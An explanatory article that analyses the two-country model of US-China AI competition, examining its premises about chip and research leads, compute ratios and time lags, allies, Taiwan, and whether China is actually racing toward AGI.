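# The Two-Country Model of US-China AI Competition and the Assumption of a Lasting American Lead

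## The two-country model and its premises

The two-country model of AI competition treats the development of advanced artificial intelligence as a contest between the United States and China, each acting as one decision-maker. Most versions hold that the United States is ahead because it has better chips and produces more of the research that matters, and predict that it will stay ahead for as long as the contest lasts. Bankers, government advisers and AI companies all use the model. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, opens by describing the two countries as "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades. *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models,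 is built on the same idea and names access to chips as the most important ingredient of AI. Some scholars think the race is largely an American story about China, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in a passage that appears in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers need chips, algorithms, data and skilled people to make one. An essay from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives a shorter list, a triad of data, algorithms and computing power, and argues that policymakers neglected computing power.

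The AI model itself is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between the units, called weights or parameters, determine what the program does with an input. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to The Star's *China's top AI players* (2026).

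The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers arrive at these numbers in stages. They first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, then clean it and remove duplicates. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, processors designed for this kind of arithmetic. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refining. In post-training, developers refine it with smaller, chosen sets of examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that a computer can check, such as working code. Post-training uses less computing power than pre-training but far more labour.

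Compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models, still matters after training ends. Many recent models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and every step takes chip time. Researchers also need chips to test new ideas before committing large training runs to them.

"Algorithms" here means the design of the network, the training recipe, and the tricks that make a training run stable or cheap. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less compute, so they can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Skilled people find these methods and run the training, but it is less clear how many people that takes. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, counted 177 contributors to Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and more than 3,000 to Google's Gemini 2.5, though companies differ in whom they credit.

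A developer can also get a good model, though not the best one, more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because the method needs a stronger model to copy from, it spreads capabilities without directly advancing the frontier. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the data centres cost much more. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calculates that the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone.

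### The main developers

The leading American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google (Gemini). Meta and xAI have also trained large models. More companies compete in China. DeepSeek became famous abroad in January 2025, when its R1 model came closer to the American models than most observers had expected. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and Tencent makes the Hunyuan models. Three start-ups that the Chinese press calls "tigers" compete with these larger firms: Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai (GLM), and MiniMax.

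Most of the Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, while the leading American ones mostly keep theirs private. Baidu, a Chinese company that had kept its models closed, has since released the weights of some of its flagship models, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Openness has brought users, and at one point in mid-July 2026 Chinese companies supplied the five most used models and six of the top ten on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models, according to Fortune (2026). The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi.

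### The six premises

Written out in full, the two-country model with a lasting American lead consists of six premises.

1. Two countries decide the outcome. No third country matters enough to change it, and neither do companies acting against their own government's wishes.
2. The United States leads in advanced chips: its companies have more of them, and better ones, than Chinese companies do.
3. The United States leads in high-impact AI research, meaning the published work that others build on and the methods that companies keep to themselves.
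4. Both leads last through the decisive period, the years in which AI becomes powerful enough to settle the contest. Forecasters usually place that period at the point where AI systems take over the work of improving AI.
5. Input leads produce a capability lead. An input lead is an advantage in what AI is made from, such as chips, researchers or money. A capability lead is an advantage in what the best models can do, usually given as the months the follower needs to match them.
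6. The size of the capability lead shapes how AI is developed: how hard each side races, and how much time the leader can spare for safety.

People draw several conclusions from this chain of premises, and the failure of one premise does not undermine all of them. If a third actor mattered, or if Washington could not steer American companies, American models might still be ahead of Chinese ones. But a treaty between the two governments would no longer cover everyone able to build a dangerous system, and a company's caution might depend on its lead over a domestic rival rather than over Chinese developers.

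Export controls are the US and allied rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If the US lost its chip lead, these controls would have little left to protect, and the forecast of better American models would rest on research alone. Losing the research lead would matter less to anyone who thinks compute decides the contest, but it would remove the fallback for when China catches up in chips and much of the reason for guarding American methods as a national asset.

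How long a lead lasts is a separate question from how large it is. If the American leads are real but end too soon, present-day comparisons can all be correct without showing who will be ahead in the decisive period, and export controls would delay China without securing an American victory. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* forecast that the United States would keep its lead in AI supercomputers for at least another six years. That forecast covers a decisive period in 2028 but not one in 2033.

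The step from inputs to capabilities can fail even if every earlier step holds, and one version of the model omits it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a commentary from May 2025, predicted that Chinese models would likely match American ones that year while the United States kept a large advantage in total compute. On this view, the forecast of better American models is wrong, and any plan that relies on a lead of months fails. The remaining economic and strategic claim is that the country with more chips can put more AI to work. The blogger Scott Alexander adds a further stage in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which divides the race into compute, models and applications. A country could lead in the first two and lose in the third. JPMorganChase's analysts think China is betting on roughly that outcome by aiming for wide and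 rapid adoption of models that are good enough.

The forecast that American models will stay in front does not depend on the sixth premise, that the size of the lead affects how people behave, but several policy arguments do. Some people argue that the United States can slow down for safety if its lead is comfortable, and others argue that it cannot because the lead is thin. The premise also underlies a strategy that Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call a US National Project, in which the American government races to build AI far beyond human ability and uses it to establish control over AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the strategy in order to warn against it. Their rough chronology of the ways it could fail begins with an insufficient American lead, and they add that it is "not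 a given" that the present lead will last.

### "Why America Wins"

The clearest statement of the model is Alexander's blog post "Why America Wins", subtitled "In a word: compute". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 24 April 2025. Earlier that month the group had released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, a process often called an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, China trails the United States by three to six months through 2028. It steals American methods and even finished models but never quite closes the gap. Many readers thought this underrated China, and Alexander wrote the post in response.

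Alexander starts from the supply chain. The best AI chips come from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Since 2022 the American government has used that dependence to keep advanced chips from China, though there have been many leaks through loopholes and smuggling. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced chips suitable for AI, China about 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027. It also estimated that the controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese companies by around 60%, and cited public reports that these companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies.

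The post explains why five times the compute gives the United States a lead of only a few months. American compute stays scattered among rival companies, while in the scenario China gathers most of its own into one national project, so the largest American project is only modestly ahead. Alexander departs here from the strict form of the model, which treats the United States as a single actor.

Alexander argues that China could not make its own chips quickly enough to matter by 2027. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was well behind TSMC, whose process relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print chip patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML has ever built EUV machines. He grants that China has a big advantage in energy, but a data centre needs power only for the chips it has, and he expects the United States to find enough for 2027 and 2028.

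The longest part of the post deals with talent. China has four times the American population and graduates twice as many doctoral students in science and engineering, so its researchers might find better methods and make up for the missing chips. Alexander gives three reasons to doubt it. Secrets leak, to begin with. Companies learn from each other's papers and products and hire away each other's staff, which makes it hard for either country to get far ahead in methods. Secondly, he thinks that if there is a gap in methods, the United States is probably on the right side of it. Early reports had DeepSeek training its model for $6 million, and he prefers a later estimate of about $1.6 billion. (The two figures measure different things: the first covers a single training run, the second the company's servers.)

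His third reason is that talent matters less than it seems, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. The group had modelled a case in which AI systems as good as the best human researchers multiply the supply of research talent by 1,000 while compute stays fixed, and found that progress became only 25 times faster. Alexander argues that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would therefore matter little. Its effect depends on how progress increases with talent between these levels. If speed grew as a fixed power of talent, the same estimate would imply progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast.

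Judged against the six premises, the post relies almost entirely on chips. It depends very little on an American lead in research, and the point about leaking secrets counts against such a lead as much as against a Chinese one. Alexander says little about what the lead is for. He writes that his group worries most about AI systems that do not share human aims, and would be happiest if the two countries stopped racing and agreed on a framework. For readers who care mainly about winning, he recommends enforcing the chip controls. He thinks enforcement will determine whether the United States has a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or a strong lead that lasts to 2035 and beyond.

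Alexander acknowledges that the forecast also depends on when the intelligence explosion happens. He thought that, with enforcement as weak as it was in 2025, China might make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s. If the intelligence explosion has not happened by then, he agrees that "China will be in a strong position". He says the same of energy, since a later date favours the country that can build power plants faster.

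The group's dates have since moved in both directions. Its forecasters track an early milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. At the start of 2026 the group's leader, Kokotajlo, expected this in late 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland in early 2032, so at least one of the dates fell in the period that Alexander had conceded to China. In an update that April, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forward to mid 2028 and reported Lifland's at mid 2030. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That returns the decisive period to the years for which Alexander made his case.

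## What it means for a country to be ahead in AI

In "Why America Wins", the United States has five times as much compute as China but is only three to six months ahead in capability. A country can also be ahead in other ways, and it can lead in some while trailing in others. Analysts can compare current levels or rates of growth, whole countries or their largest AI projects, the models companies sell or the ones they keep for internal use, and who first develops a capability or how widely it is used in the economy.

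### CSET's twelve comparisons

*The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, 2020), a CSET policy brief, argues that there is "no one formula" for deciding who is winning. It compares the United States and China under twelve headings. It calls chips, data and algorithms the core elements of AI. Skilled workers, research funding and commercial investment enable AI's development. The wider economy, universities, immigration and research networks are national strengths that change more slowly and support the rest. The last two are influence over global rules and military power.

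According to the brief, the United States was stronger in semiconductors, top talent and basic research, while China excelled in commercial applications. Neither had a general advantage in data, because the value of data depends on what it is used for. Algorithms were unlikely to give either country a lasting advantage, since researchers shared so much of their work.

Even under one heading, the margin depends on the measure. The brief cites a Tsinghua University study that counted 28,536 people in the American AI workforce in late 2017 and 18,232 in the Chinese one, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Among top researchers, identified by their citation records, the count was 5,518 to 977, or 5.6 to 1. The brief appeared when Huawei could still order advanced chips from TSMC, and these figures and much of its other content are now out of date, though its list of headings is less dated.

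*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, by Stanford researchers Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), combines 42 indicators for 36 countries into one score, using weights that a panel of experts helped to set. The United States ranked first for 2023 by a wide margin, followed by China and the United Kingdom. Users can change the weights, and measuring per person moves Singapore up the ranking. The score is a reasonable summary of how much AI activity a country has, but a poor guide to who can train the best model, because a weighted sum lets strength in education or policy make up for a lack of chips, which nothing can replace in a training run.

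### Turning a ratio into a time lag

Analysts usually give input leads as ratios and capability leads in months, so comparing the two takes a conversion. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the follower's compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the follower has g^t times what it has now. It reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R, which gives

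t = ln(R) / ln(g)

The ratio R = 9 comes up in arguments about how a leading country could use its margin. Two recent estimates could serve as g. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the world's total AI compute at 3.3 times a year since 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute in newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With R = 9, the lag is about 1.8 years at the faster rate and 2.4 years at the slower one.

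Because of the logarithm, large changes in the ratio make modest changes in the lag. Doubling R adds seven months at g = 3.3 and nine months at g = 2.5. This is helpful, because estimates of China's share of world compute vary with the method of counting:

- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Five American companies owned over 70%.
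- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a later estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records and China's own production. It has about 10% of the compute added since 2022 ending up in China and 72% in the United States.
- Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects regional shares of compute, gives China about 11% when measured by electrical power. Power flatters a country whose chips need more electricity for the same work.

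The two Epoch estimates imply ratios of roughly 14 and 7. At g = 2.5, the lags are 2.9 and 2.2 years.

Most importantly, the formula leaves out the leader's own growth. It gives the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, but the leader will have advanced by then. If both countries grow at the same rate, the follower stays the same number of years behind indefinitely. To catch up, it has to grow faster, and the time this takes is ln(R) divided by the difference between the natural logarithms of the two annual growth factors. A follower that starts at one-ninth of the leader's level and grows 3.3-fold a year would need almost eight years to catch a leader growing 2.5-fold a year.

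Both values of g are also world averages, and China's rate may be lower. Epoch found that the Chinese-owned share of compute had fallen, so Chinese holdings were growing more slowly than the world's.

The length of a lead depends on how it is measured, as one data centre shows. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of AI compute, in November 2026. That was 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In Epoch AI's record of the largest sites, the leader had about 80,000 in August 2024, so Horinger was about 27 months behind the American frontier. Epoch projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 by early 2028, or about 1.5 times a year. At that pace it would take around six years to reach the present size of Colossus 2. The two figures differ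 because the first depends on how fast the leading sites grew in the past and the second on how fast Horinger is projected to grow. Huawei can also build elsewhere, so neither figure is a forecast for China as a whole.

The formula also treats all compute as alike. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If these gains come mainly from the newest chips, a trailing country that cannot buy those chips falls further behind than a comparison of raw compute suggests.

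Finally, a country's lag in capability can be shorter than its lag in compute. A follower that needs two years to reach the leader's present compute can match the leader's present models sooner, because algorithms will improve in the meantime and the follower will learn many of the improvements from the leader. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were ahead by "at least several months", well short of the two years or more that the compute ratios imply.

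### National totals and single projects

A developer can train a model only with chips it controls, so other chips in its country don't help unless it can rent or seize them. The AI Futures Project's ratio of 5 compares national totals, with 75% of the world's AI compute in the United States and 15% in China. But Google, probably the American company with the most compute, has only about 15% of the world total and does not use all of it for AI. DeepSeek has barely 1%, so the ratio between the two companies is about 15.

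In the group's scenario, China's pooled national project has 10% of world compute and the leading American company has 15–20%. Each country's total compute is unchanged, but the ratio between their largest projects falls to between 1.5 and 2 because China has put two thirds of its compute into its largest project, while the United States has put in about a quarter or less. By the formula above, that ratio gives a lead of four to seven months at g = 3.3 and five to nine months at g = 2.5, which is close to the lead the group forecast.

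In the post, China begins pooling in 2026, but there is little sign that it did. China's new five-year plan, published in March, calls for a national computing network, but its purpose is to send work to data centres with spare capacity, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). An expert quoted by China Daily (2026) compared the system to a road on which remote surgery gets the emergency lane, while the training of large models "can wait in line". A government concentrating its chips on one frontier model would presumably give that model priority.

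A larger plan was still a draft in June. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) described connected computing hubs, most of which state telecoms companies would run. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, added that discussions were at an early stage and the details could change. Even if the plan goes ahead, shared infrastructure is not a single AI project unless one developer gets priority in using it.

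Meanwhile, Chinese compute stayed dispersed. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 data centres belonging to over 60 operators and found that the largest cloud company leased a fifth of national capacity. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that have started building their own models. Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, reported that DeepSeek's founder said in November, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Public evidence can't easily rule out a secret state project, but one that held two thirds of the country's AI chips would be hard to hide because everyone else would have so few.

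The concentration that did occur was among American companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. (Google owned about a quarter of all AI compute, but its AI laboratory, DeepMind, probably used slightly less than half of that.) OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Another year at those rates would bring OpenAI's share to 13–20%, near the range that Alexander assumed for the American leader. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for itself.

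These newer figures allow a rough update of the post's comparison. If China has 10% of the world's compute and pools two thirds of it, an American project with 13–20% would be two to three times as large. Without pooling, the American project would have 7 to 10 times as much compute as the largest Chinese developer, if that developer has a fifth of China's AI compute, which is a guess from the leasing figure. Alexander assumed pooling to be cautious, so dropping the assumption strengthens his case for an American lead in compute.

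### Public and internal models

Most comparisons of the two countries' models cover only those that outsiders can use, which may not include a company's best model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. Anthropic says the model helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A ranking of publicly available models that month would have left it out. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, such rankings understate the American lead by an amount that outsiders can't determine.

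The right comparison depends on the question. Public models matter for market share because customers can only buy what is on sale, and for distillation because a rival cannot train on the answers of a model it cannot query. For AI research inside the companies, the relevant model is the best one their own staff can use, released or not.

### Better models but slower adoption

Anthropic's *2028* divides the competition into four fronts. Intelligence is about who develops the most capable models, and domestic adoption is about who uses them best in business and government. Global distribution is about whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on. Resilience, which the paper names but sets aside, means staying politically stable through the economic upheaval. Anthropic ranks intelligence first, arguing that better models also win users. That ranking suits an American developer seeking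 policies that would hold back its Chinese competitors, but the paper concedes that faster adoption could outweigh having weaker models. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, China's models are a few months behind, but China still gains the advantage by adopting them sooner.

A country with weaker models can be ahead in using AI only if the time it saves in adoption exceeds its lag in models. If country A's models are six months ahead of country B's, and a typical company takes 18 months to put a new model to use in A but nine in B, then companies in A are working with models from 18 months ago. Companies in B are using nine-month-old models, which are as good as what A had 15 months ago. B's economy therefore runs on AI that is three months more advanced, although A's laboratories are ahead. If A's lead in models were 12 months, A would be ahead in both models and use.

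A leads on intelligence and B on domestic adoption, and which lead matters depends on the outcome one cares about. B's lead matters more for productivity, while A's matters more to someone worried about AI systems taking over AI research, because a developer can use its new model the day it is ready. A's lead may also matter more for military and cyber uses, since Anthropic expects governments to field new capabilities within weeks.

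Neither country leads on every measure of real adoption. Robotaxis are the best case for B. The legal scholar Angela Zhang points out in DigiChina's forum that they had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities by early 2026 but only six American ones, although American companies began testing years earlier. She attributes this to how quickly Chinese regulators can clear the way for a technology they consider strategic. In the same forum, Schaefer cites estimates that 28% of Chinese organisations' computing has moved to the cloud, against about 60% in the United States, and cloud services are an easy way for a company to adopt AI. Inventing the best models also doesn't guarantee that people at home use them. The United States ranked 24th in the world for use of generative AI, at 28.3% of the population, according to BestHub, a technology site summarising Stanford's 2026 index.

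Adoption also requires chips, so a country whose companies are quick to adopt AI can still lack the computing capacity to serve them. Its compute deficit would then both weaken its models and limit how many people could use them.

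## Whether two countries are the right actors

Nearly all the companies that can train a frontier model are American or Chinese. Paul Triolo opposes the American chip controls and thinks neither side can win, but even he writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that companies in the two countries are "far and away the global leaders". Data centres are almost as concentrated. JPMorganChase, whose analysts call AI a two-country race, lists 53.7 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, 31.9 in China and 11.9 in the European Union. The United States and China together have about 70% of the capacity it lists, which includes data centres of every kind.

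Europe's share of AI computing is smaller still. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put it at under 5% in 2025. They estimate that all the large AI data centres publicly reported in Europe have less computing power combined than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana.

If the decisive period comes in 2027 or 2028, a third country is also unlikely to have a frontier model of its own by then, because large data centres take so long to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that one takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, so a German project approved now would not be running until the middle of 2030. The United Arab Emirates builds fastest, at about 22 months, but its best-known AI site, Stargate UAE, is an OpenAI project.

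But the premise also rules out any other way for a third country, or a company defying its own government, to change the outcome.

### American companies race each other

The historian Niall Ferguson, in a paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), describes two AI races, one between the two superpowers and one among about five companies, though he allows for as few as two or as many as a dozen. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thinks the race among companies explains more of the spending. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), he says American developers are building so many data centres because each wants to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.

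Competition among American developers matters for anyone who hopes to use the American lead to make AI safer. Suppose the leading American developer is six months ahead of the best Chinese one but only two months ahead of its nearest American rival. American developers could pause for up to six months and stay ahead of China, but only if they all paused together. A developer that paused alone for three months would fall behind its American rival and probably lose customers and staff.

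The government could make them do so, but the Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate. American companies also disagree about what the government should do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Anthropic has called for tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided". A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted stronger controls. Both sides argue that their own policy is the way to beat China.

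American policy has changed with the president, too. Key officials under Biden came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to keep advanced chips out of China. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. David Sacks, his first AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips widely. The government has repeatedly loosened export controls, including by permitting Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

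The Chinese government keeps a tighter hold on its companies. It has told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). JPMorganChase says the government has also increased its scrutiny of innovative companies that try to move abroad. But stopping people and companies from leaving is different from telling them which models to train, and China's AI chips remain spread across many competing firms.

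Defenders of the two-country model can reply that it does not require governments to run the companies. Forecasting which country will have the best AI model only requires comparing the leading company in each, and domestic competition probably makes the American leader faster. A government might also take control later. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, although *The Manhattan Trap* found in January 2025 that the idea had not yet had much influence on policy. This reply works for forecasting, but it does not support plans that treat the national lead as extra time for the United States, because nobody is currently in a position to use that time.

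### What allies can block

American companies design the best AI chips but depend on other countries to make them. Taiwan leads in manufacturing advanced chips and the Netherlands in lithography. South Korea is a leader in memory, including the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI chip and supplies it with data. JPMorganChase also lists Japan for wafers and chemicals, Germany for lithography components and Britain for chip design, and its analysts conclude that the hardware advantage is "not America's alone". Several of these countries could stop or badly disrupt the production of advanced chips, but none of them could make those chips without the others.

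So far the allies have mostly used this power as the United States wanted. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have all joined in restricting exports to China. Triolo thinks the Netherlands and Japan did so "unwillingly", after the United States issued rules in October 2022 that applied beyond its borders. In 2025 both were still resisting some American demands, such as restrictions on what their nationals may do for Chinese chipmakers. He also blames the controls for hundreds of billions of dollars in disruption to an industry that includes ASML and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. That gives the allies a continuing reason to want looser rules.

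Still, refusing to sell something is one of the easier things for a coalition to do, because each government only has to keep a rule it already has. For some equipment, only one government matters. The ban on selling EUV machines to China holds as long as the Dutch government maintains it, whatever the other allies do. That also makes the ban fragile, because a change in Dutch policy would end it.

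The allies have less in common when it comes to sharing the benefits. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule limiting access to American AI technology around the world. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. European officials worry about being cut off. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says on the Brookings podcast that the main conversation he heard at the Munich Security Conference was about what would happen to European companies if the United States blocked the models they rely on.

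How the United States treats such countries depends partly on what kind of contest it thinks it is in. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that if the contest is military, any third country may leak chips or secrets to the enemy, so the leader has good reason to withhold its best systems even from friends. Some of those friends do not want to belong to either side, and Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes middle powers that hope AI will help them stay independent of both.

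Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and they urge the United States and its partners to form a coalition that pools land, power, capital and supply chains. That coalition does not yet exist, and China would have leverage over it because China dominates the supply of many of the minerals used in chips. According to JPMorganChase, the United States was reluctant to retaliate when China restricted mineral exports in 2025.

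"The United States and its allies" can reasonably count as one actor in keeping chipmaking equipment from China, but not in deciding who may use the best models, where data centres go or how fast AI should advance, because no government can decide those things for the others.

### A war over Taiwan

Losing Taiwan would upset the forecast more than losing any other ally. Triolo argues that the race makes this loss more likely. If the Chinese government believed that American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not have. Rhodium Group's analysts expect that as chip controls put more pressure on China, it will look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

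Both arguments rest on guesses about what Chinese leaders would do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns of a greater danger of war, but gives some reasons to doubt it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless.

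If a war stopped production in Taiwan, American companies would keep the chips they already had but could add few new ones. Factories in the United States, where chipmakers have begun to expand, would still supply some. The simple conversion from ratios to years would then roughly apply, because it assumes that the leader stands still while the follower grows. Epoch AI's two estimates imply that the United States has 7 to 14 times as much AI compute as China. At those ratios, China would catch up in about three to four years if its compute doubled every year, or about five to six and a half years if it grew 1.5-fold a year. The slower rate seems more plausible, because China would also lose the Taiwanese-made chips that it now buys, smuggles or rents.

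American compute would not quite stand still, either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that data-centre operators replace their chips and servers every three to six years, so without new supplies the American stock would age and shrink. The effect of a war therefore depends on timing. If production stopped in 2027, the United States would still have far more compute than China in 2028, but it could lose that lead in the early 2030s. (This leaves out damage to data centres, cyberattacks and everything else a war between the two countries might involve.)

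### How the race story reached Washington

The two-country model also assumes that both countries are competing for the same thing. Transformer's history describes how that idea took hold in the United States. In 2017 the Chinese government alarmed American technology and defence circles by publishing a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

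Other companies used the argument against regulation. In 2018 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

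The idea shaped government policy through a different group, who worried more about AI's dangers. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. People who had worked at CSET and the White House science office did much of the work on the export controls of October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared that November, officials increasingly accepted that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would keep the advantage.

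By 2025 both American parties spoke this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators at a Senate hearing that May. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America "has to beat China", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China".

Many people had something to gain from the story, but that does not show it is false. The Transformer article grants that some of the story's advocates believe it and have legitimate concerns. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the same paper. These sources are therefore better treated as one line of research than as separate confirmations.

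### Is China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the country's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority. They found no sign of a large state project to build it. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies.

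What China wants instead, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, is economic growth through wide use of AI. Chan gives a fuller account in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), his testimony to a House committee in April. He describes Chinese developers and officials as running several other races:

- Efficiency: Chinese developers work hard to get more from each chip, for example with models that use only some of their parameters at each step.
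- Adoption: Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.
- Robotics: Unitree, a Chinese company, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robots are a priority in the latest five-year plan.
- Chips: the government is trying to build a supply chain that needs almost nothing from abroad. Chan does compare this effort to the Manhattan Project.

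On the Brookings podcast, Chan sums up the Chinese attitude as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". The difference in spending fits his account. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, less than a tenth of what the largest American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

There is evidence on the other side, some of it from the same people. Chan told the committee that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about achieving AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective, and note an announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop "general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as cautious and notes that the Chinese term sounds closer to "general-purpose AI". Edelman agrees with Chan that "race" is too simple a word,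 but he thinks racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, where politicians often use the idea of a race to justify policies they already favour.

The line in the plan is weak evidence because it commits the government to very little. The companies' stated aims are stronger evidence because companies train the models. Chan also told the committee that Chinese developers are working on coding and on agents that carry out long tasks. Those are among the abilities an AI system would need to take over AI research, so a company could get close to automating AI research while aiming only to sell software.

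It is also hard to tell from China's present spending what it would do if it had more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on ever larger models would not make sense for Chinese companies, which have less capital and fewer advanced chips. One would expect a strategy built on efficiency and adoption from a country with no interest in AGI, but also from one that wanted AGI and lacked the capital and chips to pursue it. The difference would matter a great deal if China's chip supply improved.

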